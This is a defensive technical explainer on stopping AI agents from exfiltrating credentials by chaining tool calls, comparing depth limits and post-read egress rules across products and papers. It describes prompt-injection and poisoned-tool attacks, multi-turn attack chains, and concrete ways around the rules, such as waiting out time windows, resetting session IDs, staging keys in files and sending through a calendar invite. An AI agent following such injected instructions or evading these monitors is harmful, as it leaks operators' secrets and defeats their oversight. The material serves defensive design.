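# Limiting tool-call depth and blocking network egress after credential access in AI agents

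## How separate tool calls combine into an attack

AI agents are programs in which a language model acts on files, databases and web services. An agent can steal or destroy data through a series of steps, each of which it has permission to take. Two rules are meant to prevent this. Limiting tool-call depth caps how many actions an agent may take, or how deeply those actions may nest. Blocking network egress after credential access cuts off outbound communication once the agent has read a password, an access key or other data that should stay inside the organisation.

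### The agent loop and the Model Context Protocol

An agent here is a language model run in a loop. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop. At each step the model has a history *h*, which contains the user's request and all observations, actions and results so far. From *h* the model picks either a final answer, which ends the run, or a pair (*d*, *u*), where *d* is a tool and *u* is the arguments to run it with. If the model picks a tool, the surrounding software runs it and appends the result to *h*, and the model chooses again.

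A tool call is a single request to run a function, such as `read_file` with a path or `send_email` with a recipient and a text. A session is the whole run, which may include several turns of conversation with the user. An attack chain is a sequence of tool calls that together do harm, even though the agent had permission to make each call.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes the protocol's three roles. The host is the application the user works in, such as a code editor. Servers are the processes that offer tools. Clients are connection managers inside the host, and each connects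 to exactly one server. A tool call is a short structured message containing the method (`tools/call`), the tool's name and its arguments. For example, the notes on the latest revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026) show a call to the tool `search` with the argument "otters".

That revision, final since July 28, 2026, also removed sessions from the protocol. Servers used to issue an identifier that every later request had to carry. Now each request stands alone, so the application must keep any record of earlier calls, including the record that the rules discussed here need. The change affects those rules less than it might seem, because the old identifier tied one client to one server and never covered what the agent did elsewhere.

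### A failing deployment

Shah's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)* names build-and-release pipelines first among the places where agents are going into production. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a deployment that keeps failing. The agent makes three tool calls: it reads the error log, reads the configuration file, which happens to contain an access key for the company's cloud account, and then makes a request to an outside address.

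| Tool call | Legitimate run | Malicious run |
|---|---|---|
| `read_log` | The log reports a missing package. | The log reports a missing package. It also contains a line, planted by an outsider, telling the reader to send the configuration to a "diagnostics" address. |
| `read_file` | The file comes back with the key in it. | The same file, with the same key. |
| `http_request` | The agent downloads the package from a public registry, or opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) containing the fix. | The agent posts the key to the outsider's address. |

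The two runs call the same tools in the same order. They differ in the arguments of the last call and in where the idea for that call came from.

Inspecting a tool call's arguments is of limited help to a reviewer. MITRE D3FEND's *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes data leaving inside the input parameters of a seemingly legitimate action, such as an email, an edited document, an updated customer record or even a generated image. The destination may also be legitimate. An outsider who can read the company's public repository doesn't need their own server, because the agent can put the key in a pull request description and send it to the same code host that the legitimate fix would go to. PolicyLayer's *Data exfiltration via tool chaining*, a security vendor's page, identifies the GitHub and Supabase incidents of 2025 as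 examples of this pattern, in which authorised calls carry private data to a place the attacker can read.

An agent can also leak what it has read while doing its assigned job, with no attacker involved. In the deployment example, it might paste the key into a legitimate pull request. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) reports an experiment in which models had to fill in a tool call for a harmless product offer with a customer's profile, including four protected attributes, in their context. Every model tested copied protected values into the arguments, in 20.8% to 75.0% of sessions depending on the model, and sessions with a leak exposed an average of 3.25 of the four attributes. The data were synthetic and the task was built to make such copying possible, so the rates are a poor guide to any particular deployment.

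### Why a permission check on each call falls short

The usual safeguard is a permission check, in which software checks before a tool runs whether the agent may use it with the given arguments. In the notation above, the check is a function of *d* and *u*, but whether the call does harm also depends on *h*. If two runs reach the same call through different histories, the check must give the same result for both, however carefully it is written.

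Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, give the example of a file reader and a web client that each pass their own security review. An agent with both tools can read an internal document and post its contents to an external server, though neither tool is forbidden. They distinguish per-invocation authorisation, which decides on a single call, from chain-level composition, which combines the restrictions of every tool the agent has passed through. They argue that many existing frameworks provide the first but largely omit the second, though they have an interest in saying so because they are proposing a product of the second kind. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026) makes the same criticism of the checks on agents that query databases, which assess one call at a time and don't track what the session has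 already disclosed.

Schneider and colleagues add a second case, in which a database tool cleared for confidential data passes its results to a planning tool cleared only for internal data. The confidential data are then in a tool without the access controls they require. Blocking outbound traffic does not prevent this, because the data never leave the organisation.

The design of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes the gap wider. Under its design principles, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that the server behind `read_file` has a record of one file read, the server behind `http_request` has a record of one web request, and neither operator has reason to object. Only the host handles both calls, so a rule about their combination has to be enforced in the host or in a gateway that carries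 all the traffic.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language model security, uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to hostile instructions and a way to send data out within one agent. Willison (2026) points out that a single web-fetching tool can supply both the hostile instructions and the way out, since the address it opens can carry the stolen data.

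### Where the harmful instruction comes from

The malicious run above results from prompt injection, in which an agent reads content containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. Security writers call this form indirect, and use "direct" for instructions typed straight into the model's input. Indirect injection works because the model receives everything as text in one history. Shen and colleagues write that a model cannot reliably distinguish retrieved data from commands to obey, and that the protocol does not enforce the boundary either. The outsider can therefore attack without an account at the company by getting a sentence into something the agent will read.

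When a malicious user gives the agent its orders, perhaps through a hijacked account, there is no injected text to find. The attacker spreads the goal over several turns so that each request looks reasonable. In an example from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), the user has the agent compress a document, then delete the original as a duplicate, then delete all compressed files to save space, which destroys the last copy.

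The tool itself may also be malicious. Models choose tools by reading descriptions written by the tools' suppliers, and CrowdStrike's *How Agentic Tool Chain Attacks Threaten AI Agent Security* (2026) describes how a supplier can exploit this. In its first example, the description of an `add_numbers` tool tells the model to read the user's private login key and pass it along in a spare field called `sidenote`. The tool still returns the correct sum, but the key has been stolen. In a variant, the description of one tool changes how the agent uses another. For example, a metrics calculator's description says that reports sent by email should always copy in a certain address. A supplier may also offer a harmless `fetch_data` tool and weeks later add a hidden step that sends the data elsewhere.

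These attacks evade different defences. A list of tools that can send data out would probably include email and web requests but not a calculator, so the `sidenote` trick would get past it. With the altered `fetch_data`, the theft happens on the supplier's server during what the host records as one ordinary call, so there is no chain of calls to interrupt.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications has a category that covers such chains. OWASP, a non-profit known for ranking software security risks, published the list in December 2025 and says more than 100 industry experts contributed (OWASP, 2025). The second entry, ASI02, is "Tool Misuse and Exploitation". *Agentic Security*, a slide deck by one of the list's leaders, explains that it covers legitimate tools used in harmful sequences that stay "in policy" and within the agent's permissions (Sotiropoulos, 2026). In the deck's example, a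 tool accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". Crafted input leads the agent to treat valid records as old, delete them, and email the summary and the affected data out through a permitted tool. The list has separate entries for some causes, such as hijacked goals (ASI01) and poisoned tools (ASI04), so one incident can fall under several entries.

### Call count, call depth and delegation depth

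Talk of limiting the "depth" or "length" of a chain is ambiguous, and the ambiguity matters because the possible readings lead to different limits.

Call count is the number of tool calls made so far in a turn or session. Li and colleagues use this measure when they give the length of their attack chains as two to six. Call depth is how many calls are nested inside one another, as when tool A calls tool B, which calls tool C. *ETDI* (2025), a proposed security extension to MCP, uses the term in this sense and proposes a maximum depth to protect against denial of service, where deep nesting exhausts a system's resources. That limit is not intended to prevent theft. Delegation depth is how many levels of agents have been started by other agents.

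In the deployment example, the agent makes three calls in sequence, so the call count is 3. No call runs inside another, so the call depth is 1, and there is no second agent, so the delegation depth is 0. If the agent instead calls a single `repair_deployment` tool that calls the file reader and the web client, the call depth rises to 2, but a counter that registers only the agent's own requests reads 1. If the agent hands the whole job to a second agent, the delegation depth becomes 1, and the second agent's count starts from zero if the software counts each agent separately. The theft is the same in each arrangement and requires, at minimum, only a read and a send.

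### The two rules

A depth limit blocks any tool call that would exceed a fixed maximum. The operator chooses whether that maximum applies to the call count, the call depth or the delegation depth.

Once a session has included a sensitive read, the egress rule blocks every call to a sink. A sensitive read is a call that returns a credential or other data marked as not to leave the organisation, and a sink is a tool or channel through which data can leave. To apply the rule, the software keeps a session label, which many authors call taint, recording the most sensitive data the session has touched. In the version by Schneider and colleagues, if a file reader forbids external transmission, the prohibition applies to the entire session and no later tool can lift it.

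An operator could write either rule into the agent's instructions, but the agent may not keep following it. *Data Agents Under Attack* describes how, over a long session, query results can push the original policies out of the model's limited context, so that the agent returns tax records it had refused at the start. Alternatively, separate software can enforce the rule by checking each call before it runs. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing such rules, assumes a monitor of this kind, whose goal is to block violations even when the agent deliberately proposes them. The agent may request calls but may not alter the policy. Such a rule does not depend on the model recognising the attack, however persuasive the planted line in the log was. It does depend on people having written the right rule and labelled the right data, and *Agenra* acknowledges that a monitor cannot enforce a requirement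 that is missing from the policy.

The egress rule also doesn't distinguish requests by purpose. In both runs of the deployment example, the agent reads the key and then calls `http_request`, and the rule, applied as stated, blocks the request. This stops the attacker in one run but breaks a legitimate deployment in the other, unless someone has made an exception for the package registry or the code host. An exception for the code host could let an attacker extract the key through a pull request.

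## Limits on call depth: what they count and what they stop

### The call-stack verifier in ETDI

*ETDI* (Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, June 2025), a proposed security extension to MCP, includes a depth limit as one of five checks on how tools call one another. The limit is part of the proposal's call-stack verification. Most of the proposal concerns digital signatures that let a client notice when a supplier has altered a tool.

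A call stack is a list of the calls in progress. While `repair_deployment`, the combined tool from the deployment example, waits for the file reader, the stack contains the calls to both tools. When the file reader returns its result, the call to it comes off the stack. The tool that makes a call is the caller, and the tool it calls is the callee.

The verifier keeps a stack for each session and compares every attempted call with a policy. It looks for five kinds of violation:

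- **Forbidden pairs.** The policy lists which callers may use which callees, so that tool A may call tool B while tool C may not call tool D.
- **Privilege increases.** A tool with few permissions calls a tool with more, without explicit approval. The verifier finds these cases by comparing the two tools' authorisation scopes.
- **Circular calls.** A tool calls itself, directly or through others, as when A calls B and B calls A. The policy can make exceptions.
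- **Excessive depth.** The call would exceed the maximum number of nested calls.
- **Excessive rate.** A particular tool receives more calls in a given period than the policy allows.

A violation leads to a block, a log entry or an alert, depending on the policy. According to the project's code documentation, ETDI's *Attack Prevention*, the software rejects a violating call before any of the tool's code runs. The operator can set the maximum depth for a whole server or for one tool. The sample settings are 5 for a server and 3 for a tool, while ETDI's *Getting Started* uses 10. None of these numbers comes with evidence about which attacks it would stop.

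The paper justifies the depth maximum by denial of service, not theft. The code documentation adds that overly complex interactions might obscure malicious activity.

The check on pairs comes closer to a defence against theft. In a sample from the documentation, a tool named `sensitive_tool` lists `network_tool` among its blocked callees. Unlike the egress rule, this check applies only if the sensitive tool makes the network call itself. Usually, the sensitive tool returns its data to the agent and comes off the stack before the agent calls `network_tool`, so the stack contains no forbidden pair.

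The paper is somewhat ambiguous here, because it also describes the verifier as enforcing rules on the order of calls during a session, which is a looser idea than a stack. An implementation that kept finished calls on its list could catch the read followed by the send, but its depth maximum would then limit the number of calls, and ordinary long runs would hit it. The paper reports no tests that would settle how the verifier behaves. It also warns that every component has to route its calls through the policy check, since any bypass would undermine the system.

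### Counting calls and counting levels

A count limit and a nesting limit look almost the same in code. This is a count limit:

```
calls = 0                        # one counter per session

function call_tool(tool, args):
    if calls >= MAX_CALLS:
        return error("call limit reached")
    calls = calls + 1
    return run(tool, args)
```

And this is a nesting limit:

```
depth = 0                        # one counter per line of nested calls

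function call_tool(tool, args):
    if depth >= MAX_DEPTH:
        return error("depth limit reached")
    depth = depth + 1
    result = run(tool, args)     # the tool may use call_tool itself
    depth = depth - 1            # also needed when run() fails
    return result
```

The difference is the subtraction near the end. If both maximums are 3 and an agent makes ten calls one after another, the count limit stops the fourth call, but the nesting limit stops none because the depth returns to zero when each call finishes. Dhanave, a developer, presents a nesting limit of this kind, along with caps on cost and running time, in notes on a Go training course.

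Parallel calls complicate both versions. Two calls could each read the counter as 2 before either adds to it, and both would then run, exceeding a maximum of 3. The check and the addition must therefore be one indivisible step. A shared depth counter overstates the depth of parallel calls, since three of them would raise it to 3 although none is inside another. Each call should instead receive its depth from its caller.

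### Limits in shipped products

Several products have a cap that could be mistaken for a limit on tool calls but counts turns. The `max_turns` option in Anthropic's guide to building agents, *How the agent loop works*, counts round trips in which the model requests tools and gets the results, and each trip can include several calls. In Anthropic's example, an agent repairs failing tests by running them, reading two files, editing one file and running the tests again. It makes five calls in three round trips, and a cap of two round trips would have stopped it before the edit. The cap in TanStack's *maxIterations* also counts model turns, and TanStack directs developers to a separate mechanism for limiting tool calls. Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent* defines a turn as one model call plus any tool execution that follows.

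Other products count the calls themselves. LangChain, a library for building agents, can cap all calls or only those to one named tool. Waxell's *Recursion Bound Policy* has separate caps on tool calls, delegation depth, reasoning steps and user turns. OxideShield's *AgenticGuard*, a commercial product, has one cap on calls per session and another on nesting. The nesting cap works only if the developer's code marks where each nested operation begins and ends.

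Some software that lets one agent start others, known as subagents, limits delegation depth. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* covers the coding agent Claude Code, OpenAI's *Subagents* covers the coding agent Codex, and OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* covers the OpenClaw agent platform.

| Product | What the limit counts | Default | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
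| Agent SDK (Anthropic) | Tool-use turns | No limit | The run ends with an error result. |
| Strands Agents | Turns | No limit | Tools already requested finish, then the run stops. |
| LangChain | Tool calls | No limit | Excess calls fail, and the agent continues. The developer can choose to stop the run instead. |
| Waxell | Tool calls | 25 | The 25th call fails, so 24 can run. |
| Waxell | Delegation depth | 3 | The policy blocks an agent at depth 3. |
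| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Delegation depth | 3 | Subagents at depth 3 can't start others. |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Delegation depth | 1 | The main agent can start subagents, which can't start others. |
| OpenClaw | Delegation depth | 5 | Subagents at depth 5 can't start others. |

The same setting can have different effects in different products. Waxell blocks once the counter reaches the limit, so an operator who wants 25 calls has to enter 26. LangChain's setting is the number of calls allowed. A delegation limit of 1 permits one layer of subagents in Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw, but none in Waxell, where one layer requires a limit of 2.

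Products also differ in how they enforce a delegation limit. Claude Code and OpenClaw remove the tool for starting subagents from an agent at the limit. Claude Code makes an exception for a fork, a subagent that inherits the current conversation. A fork at the limit keeps the tool in its list but gets an error when it tries to use it.

### Why theft fits under the limit

To steal a key, an agent has to obtain it and send it somewhere. A limit of two or more calls per session lets the agent read the key with one call and send it with another. A limit of one call stops it from doing both through separate tools, but also stops it from reading the deployment log and then acting on what it found.

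The malicious run in the deployment example takes three calls because the agent picks up the planted instruction by reading the log. An attacker often needs fewer. A poisoned tool description is in the model's context before the first call, and a malicious user can type the instruction directly. If the agent has a shell (a tool that runs arbitrary commands), a single command can read the configuration file and post it to an outside address, so even *N* = 1 permits the theft.

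Attacks appear to take fewer tool calls than legitimate tasks, so an operator could not set a limit that blocks attacks without also blocking legitimate tasks. The attack chains in *STAC* are two to six calls long, whereas Anthropic's small test repair takes five calls and the company describes complex tasks as chaining dozens. A limit that allows the repair would also allow an agent to read a credential and send it out, which takes two calls.

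Capping turns instead of calls leads to the same result. The model normally needs to see the key before it can write the key into an outgoing request, so the theft takes two turns. A cap of one turn would stop this form of theft, but it would also stop any task in which the agent has to react to what it has read.

A nesting limit fails for a different reason. The agent loop, which OpenAI's *Running agents* also describes, is flat. The model makes every call itself, and the calls from one step finish before the next step begins. Call depth therefore rises to 1 during a call and returns to 0 afterwards, however many calls the run contains. A maximum depth of 1 or more never blocks a call in such a run, and a maximum of 0 would forbid all tool calls.

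Some calls do nest, as when a tool uses other tools or starts a subagent, but an attacker who controls what the agent does doesn't need nested calls. The host may also be unable to count them. Dhanave mentions an MCP server that itself calls another service. The host records only its own call to the server, so several layers of calls could register as a depth of 1 unless every server reports its own calls.

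A nesting limit stops a theft only if the agent cannot reach the file or cannot reach the network without exceeding the limit. An operator who knew that a particular nested tool was dangerous would do better to forbid it by name, as ETDI's list of pairs allows.

### What the limits do bound

A count limit ends a runaway loop. Suppose the agent in the deployment example keeps retrying a deployment that can't succeed because the package no longer exists. No attacker is involved and the agent has permission to make every call, but each attempt costs money. Anthropic explains that without a limit, the loop runs until the model finishes on its own, which can take a long time on open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase". The company recommends a spending cap as a default for agents in production.

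Waxell likewise presents its four caps as a control on runaway recursion, which it places under unbounded consumption in OWASP's list of risks for language model applications. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends limiting request rates and parallel calls to prevent resource exhaustion. These purposes match the denial-of-service argument in *ETDI* and fairly describe what a counter can do.

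Delegation limits address growth that can be much faster than a loop's. If every agent starts *b* subagents and delegation may go *d* levels deep, the total number of subagents is *b* + *b*² + … + *b*ᵈ. OpenClaw's defaults allow five active subagents per agent and five levels. Those settings alone would let a single session have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 subagents active at once, though in practice the machine's capacity or the budget would probably run out first. Cutting the depth to two reduces the maximum to 30.

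OpenAI cites this kind of growth as the reason for keeping the Codex default at one level. At a higher setting, a broad instruction to delegate can lead each new agent to start more agents, which increases token use (the amount of text the models process), delay and the load on the user's machine. Codex also limits open agent threads to six by default, but OpenAI warns that deeper recursion still increases all three under this cap.

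A count limit also bounds how much a hijacked agent can do. If the agent reads the planted instruction in the result of call *k*, the attacker has at most *N* − *k* calls left, or 24 if *N* = 25 and *k* = 1. This helps somewhat against damage that has to proceed item by item, such as sending a fraudulent message to each of a thousand customers through a tool that takes one recipient at a time. It does little to protect a secret that fits in one message. Reading the secret and sending it separately takes two calls, so the limit prevents this only if the hijack happens at call *N* − 1 or later. An attacker can't always choose when the hijack happens, but the operator can't rely on it happening that late.

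### Making silent recursion visible

Dhanave defends depth limits on other grounds. Someone will notice an excessive bill, Dhanave argues, but an agent that recurses a thousand levels deep may finish "successfully" because every step succeeds and nothing raises an alarm. A depth check turns that silent recursion into an error, so Dhanave rates the depth cap above the cost cap.

This seems right for nested calls. A check at level 5 takes effect long before a thousand levels are billed. It doesn't help with a flat loop, where a thousand successful calls never raise the depth above 1, so the call count is the figure to watch. The argument is also based on a course exercise rather than a record of failures in use, which makes it hard to tell how often such recursion occurs.

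Whether anyone learns that an agent hit a limit depends on the product. OpenAI classes a run that hits its turn limit as a runtime failure, and Anthropic's kit returns an error that names the limit. By default, LangChain returns an error to the model for the excess call and lets the run continue, so a person may never learn of it unless the developer records the event. Waxell can warn instead of blocking. AWS relies on call metrics, where it expects runaway loops and unusual patterns to appear.

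Dhanave's code also logs each call's depth, tool, shortened arguments and parent call. An investigator can use the parent links to reconstruct which call led to which. The log is useful even after a theft that the depth limit would not have prevented.

### Gaps in the counting and their remedies

Even when a limit suits the job, it can fail if it doesn't count everything the agent does. The simplest example is a cap on turns in an agent that makes parallel calls. As TanStack notes, one model turn can produce many tool calls, so a limit of ten turns doesn't cap the number of calls. Counting each call just before it runs fixes this.

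A limit on the number of calls does not restrict what a single call can do. One database command can delete every customer record, and one shell command can start a script that sends a thousand requests. For such tools, the operator can cap the effect of each call, for example by limiting how many rows a command may change or how many recipients a message may have. Replacing the shell with narrower tools also limits what each call can do, but it makes the agent less flexible.

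A limit on one named tool doesn't stop an agent from using another tool for the same job. If the operator caps `http_request`, an agent that also has `send_email` can switch to it. The switch may not be malicious, since Anthropic reports that Claude typically tries a different approach after a denial. A single cap across all tools that do the same job closes this gap.

Counters also reset. Strands Agents starts a new count every time the developer's program invokes the agent. In the JavaScript version of LangChain, the per-run limit counts only the calls made since the user's last message. The malicious user in the earlier *STAC* example therefore gets the full number of calls again with each request. LangChain also offers a per-thread limit, which counts calls across all runs in a conversation.

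A user can get around a per-conversation limit by opening another conversation. A limit set outside the agent and tied to the agent's or the user's identity still applies in the new conversation. AWS describes per-agent rate limits at the gateway through which all tool calls pass, and Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a sliding rate limiter at the same point. A sliding limiter counts the calls made in the most recent period, such as the last minute. It slows down a flood of calls, but an attacker who needs only two can stay below the limit.

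When a call limit applies to each agent separately, delegation raises the total a session can make. Suppose an agent may make 25 calls and uses four of them to start subagents, each with its own 25. The session can then make 125 calls. A limit on delegation depth doesn't prevent this, because all four subagents are on the first level. A limit on how many run at once doesn't prevent it either, because new subagents can start when others finish. Claude Code allows 20 at a time by default but doesn't limit the total over a session, and a resumed subagent counts toward the 20 but can start even when the limit has been reached.

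The remedy is one budget for the whole delegation tree. Each new subagent receives a reference to the shared counter instead of its own counter. Anthropic's kit limits spending this way. Subagents' spending counts toward the session's cap, and once the total reaches the cap, the software blocks new subagents and stops any still running in the background. Spending is a poor measure of harm, because reading data and sending it out cost very little, but the same design would work for calls.

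With a shared budget, one runaway or hijacked subagent can use up the calls and leave the others unable to finish. The parent can guard against this by giving each subagent a fixed share of the remaining calls. This keeps the total bounded, but a subagent with a hard task may run out while another has calls to spare.

Finally, the counter may not be running. Waxell's policy takes its numbers from the surrounding software and treats a missing number as zero. Waxell warns that the check has no effect if that software never increments the call count. OxideShield's nesting limit also depends on the developer's code marking each nested operation. A stricter design would refuse to run tools when the counter is missing. Operators of either product can at least test the limit by setting it very low and confirming that a call fails.

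## Blocking network egress after a credential read: how the rule is written

The egress rule depends on what the agent reads, whereas a depth limit treats reading a log and reading an access key alike. A session starts in an open state, where the agent may use all its tools. A sensitive read moves the session into a restricted state, where the software responds to any call to a sink by denying it, asking a person to approve it, or ending the session.

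```
state = OPEN                          # one state per session

function call_tool(tool, args):
    if is_sensitive_read(tool, args):
        state = RESTRICTED
    if state == RESTRICTED and is_sink(tool, args):
        return on_match(tool, args)   # deny, ask for approval or end the session
    result = run(tool, args)
    if contains_secret(result):
        state = RESTRICTED
    return result
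```

The rule updates the state before the sink check because one call can be both a sensitive read and a call to a sink. For example, a shell command can post the configuration file to an outside address, and the check would miss it if the state changed only after the command had run. The test on the result covers secrets in unexpected places. The rule allows a download before a sensitive read but blocks the same download afterward.

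Whoever writes the rule still has to decide what `is_sensitive_read` and `is_sink` match, what `on_match` does, and whether anything returns the session to the open state.

Some designs have more than two states. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026) describes a monitor for coding agents with four levels of confidentiality (Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret). The monitor keeps a label *T* for everything in the agent's context, starting at Public. When the agent reads a file *r* with label σ(*r*), *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*r*), the higher of the two. A sample rule permits the upload of *r* only if *T* ⊔ σ(*r*) is Public or the destination is on a list of approved hosts. With two levels instead of four, this would be the two-state machine above with an exception for approved hosts.

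### What counts as a sensitive read

The simplest test compares file paths with a list of patterns. The sample policy by Sistla and colleagues labels one inventory file, matched by its exact path, and every file whose path ends in `/id_rsa`, the usual name for a private login key. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a design for authorising MCP calls, users designate the sensitive paths. A path list is predictable, but it covers only the locations somebody thought to include. In the deployment example, a pattern for `.env` files, where developers often keep passwords, would miss a key in `config/deploy.yaml`.

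A looser method searches the text of the command. In Zeph's *risk_chain.rs* (2026), a source file from an open-source agent, the fragments `.env`, `/etc/shadow` and `/.ssh/` mark a call as a sensitive read, and words such as `api_key`, `password` and `credential` mark it as credential access. The code never examines file contents, so `cat config/deploy.yaml` is not marked even if the file contains a key. But searching source code for `process.env`, a common JavaScript expression, counts as a sensitive read.

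A rule writer can also tag tools as sensitive instead of matching text. This works well for a tool that only fetches passwords, but badly for a general one like `read_file`. With the tag, opening even a harmless file restricts the session, and without it, the session stays unrestricted after the agent opens the configuration file.

Scanning the data itself can find a key in an unexpected place if the key has a recognisable form. Many access keys do, but customer lists and legal memos usually don't. *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026) proposes scoring each call's parameters, with more weight on credential strings and encoded content than on file paths. *SafeFlow* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, combines methods by giving each label, such as `CREDENTIAL_ACCESS`, both text patterns and a mapping from tools.

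### What counts as a sink

Zeph treats its `fetch` and `web_scrape` tools as network egress, along with any command text that contains `curl`, `wget`, `ssh` or one of five other fragments. The list has no entry for `git push`, the command that opens a pull request or a script that makes its own connection. One fragment, `nc` followed by a space, is meant to match a networking program but also matches the end of "async ", so a search for the programming phrase `async def` counts as egress. Zeph also marks a request to the developer's own machine the same way as one to a stranger's server, whereas *Options, Not Clicks* puts internal network addresses in a separate category.

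Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model*, the documentation of a program that starts and coordinates coding agents, has a longer list. It tags pull requests, comments, `git push` and `web.fetch` as external communication. Including `web.fetch` fits Willison's point that the address of a request can carry stolen data.

Any list of tools can omit one with an unexpected side effect. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, gives the example of a policy that requires approval for email to outsiders. The agent invites an outsider to a meeting instead, and the calendar tool sends the details in the invitation. Tallam proposes attaching the rule to a capability that both tools need, transmit-external, though somebody still has to notice that the calendar tool needs it.

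### How long the restriction lasts

A windowed rule applies only for a fixed number of calls, or a fixed time, after the read. If the read is call *i*, the send is call *j* and the window is *w* calls, the rule blocks the send when 0 < *j* − *i* ≤ *w*. An agent that makes *w* harmless calls after the read can then send whatever it read.

The window can be as short as one call. footprintjs' *Sequence governance (recipe)* provides sample code for forbidding a sequence of tool calls in the agent library agentfootprint, such as `runPython` followed by any Slack tool. The code compares the forbidden sequence with the end of the call history, so it misses the sequence if the agent calls any other tool in between. A developer could fix this by searching the whole history for the earlier call.

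ChainWatch is a proxy that would sit between an MCP client and its servers. Its rule R3 blocks a network call carrying data from a sensitive read up to five steps earlier, so it doesn't apply if the agent makes five harmless calls between the read and the send. The rules operate within a window of ten calls, which Narayan and colleagues chose because documented attacks took four to seven. The researchers assume that the attacker can't discover these settings, but an agent could easily make five ordinary calls between reading a configuration file and contacting a server anyway.

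ChainWatch has not been implemented. Narayan and colleagues checked it only by tracing five attack scenarios through the rules on paper, using feature values they assigned for illustration. The traces don't always follow the rules. R3 requires a read at a late stage of an attack, but in the bank-fraud scenario it fires on a transfer without one. The only reads before that transfer are of a balance and a list of payees, at the two earliest stages. The traces are therefore weak evidence of how running software would behave.

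Zeph keeps a history of the last 20 calls and clears it at the end of each turn. If 19 harmless calls follow the credential read, the next call pushes the read out of the history, and the named rules no longer match. A malicious user can also avoid a match by requesting the read in one message and the send in the next, although a separate component tracks risk across turns.

Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released in August 2026, can define the window as a length of time. The sample policy in AWS's *Temporal policies* uses the operator `formerly within 1h` to check whether a share sale was approved in the past hour. An egress rule could use the same operator to forbid a send after a read, but an agent could get past it by waiting more than an hour. The customer also generates the session ID, and each condition is checked only against events recorded under the same ID, so a new ID starts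 with an empty history.

The argument for a permanent restriction is that as long as the key remains in the agent's history, the agent can send it after fifty calls as easily as after one.

In Tallam's architecture, reading a confidential document triggers a decision called Narrow, which removes the external-send capability for the rest of the session. An agent with the capability set *K* continues with *K* \ {write-external}. A subagent can receive only capabilities that its parent still has, so starting one after the read doesn't restore the ability to send data out. Schneider and colleagues' Dynamic Security Control Compositor likewise raises the session label permanently. Tallam implemented and timed only the core of the policy engine, which reaches a decision in microseconds, and left testing the full system with a live agent for later work.

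A call limit can make a windowed rule behave like a permanent one. If a turn allows at most 20 calls, Zeph's history never drops a read before the turn ends. ChainWatch's five-step window would need a limit of six calls, which is too few for much ordinary work.

Even a permanent restriction on a session ends with the session, so the agent could copy the key into a scratch file for a later session to read. Labels on files prevent this if the later session starts with the saved labels. In an example by Sistla and colleagues, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a sensitive inventory over it and runs the same upload command again. The monitor allows the first upload but denies the second, because the copying has given the report the inventory's label. Labelling files also makes the restriction narrower. The copy command doesn't show the inventory to the agent, so the label *T* on the agent's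 context stays low and the agent can still upload other public files.

Some tasks need network access restored after the credential read. *SafeFlow* does not let a model's written explanation clear a label, so a hijacked agent cannot remove one by arguing for it. Tallam's design can roll the agent and its capabilities back to an earlier checkpoint. That would be a reasonable way to lift the restriction if the checkpoint predates the read and no copy of the credential survives in a file.

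| Design | What starts the restriction | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| footprintjs | A call to a named tool | The next call only |
| Narayan and colleagues (unimplemented) | A read that a classifier places late in an attack | Five steps |
| Zeph | Fragments in the command text | Up to 20 calls for the named rules, within one turn |
| AWS | An event that the policy specifies | A set time, such as one hour, under one session ID |
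| Tallam | A read of a class of document that the policy specifies | The rest of the session |
| Sistla and colleagues | A read of a file with a high label | The rest of the run, with separate labels on files |

### What happens on a match

The software can deny the call and let the run continue, or it can end the run. footprintjs recommends denying the call when the model should find another way to do the task, and ending the run when security requires it. Denying the call gives a legitimate agent a chance to finish without the network, but it also lets a hijacked agent try again, and each attempt may reach a sink that the rule's author forgot to list. Schneider and colleagues use both responses. In one of their scenarios, the system blocks a cloud upload after a query for confidential data. In another, it revokes the session when an agent that has read a restricted legal memo tries to send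 something out.

The error message matters if the run can continue or resume. footprintjs argues that explaining the rule would help the model test its limits, so agentfootprint's default halt message says only that the tool is not available. Developers can write their own message, but it must not leak protected data, even by mentioning how many social security numbers the file contains.

*Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data without visible signs, gives user approval and logging for later audit as alternatives to blocking. Approval lets necessary requests through but depends on the user recognising bad ones. Logging helps an investigator but doesn't stop the key from being sent, and Tallam points out that a sent email can't be recalled.

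Tallam also describes a decision called Modify, which changes a request or its result. In one example, it replaces personal details in a document with tokens before the agent receives them. If access keys were replaced the same way, the agent would have nothing useful to steal, and the session might not need the restriction.

Zeph scores each turn instead of applying a fixed response. A sensitive read or credential access adds 0.3 to the turn's score, and a network call adds 0.4. If the network call follows a sensitive read, the rule `exfil_read_then_send` adds another 0.5, for a total of 1.2. If it follows credential access, `cred_then_egress` adds another 0.4, for a total of 1.1. Zeph recommends a block once the total reaches a threshold set by the calling code.

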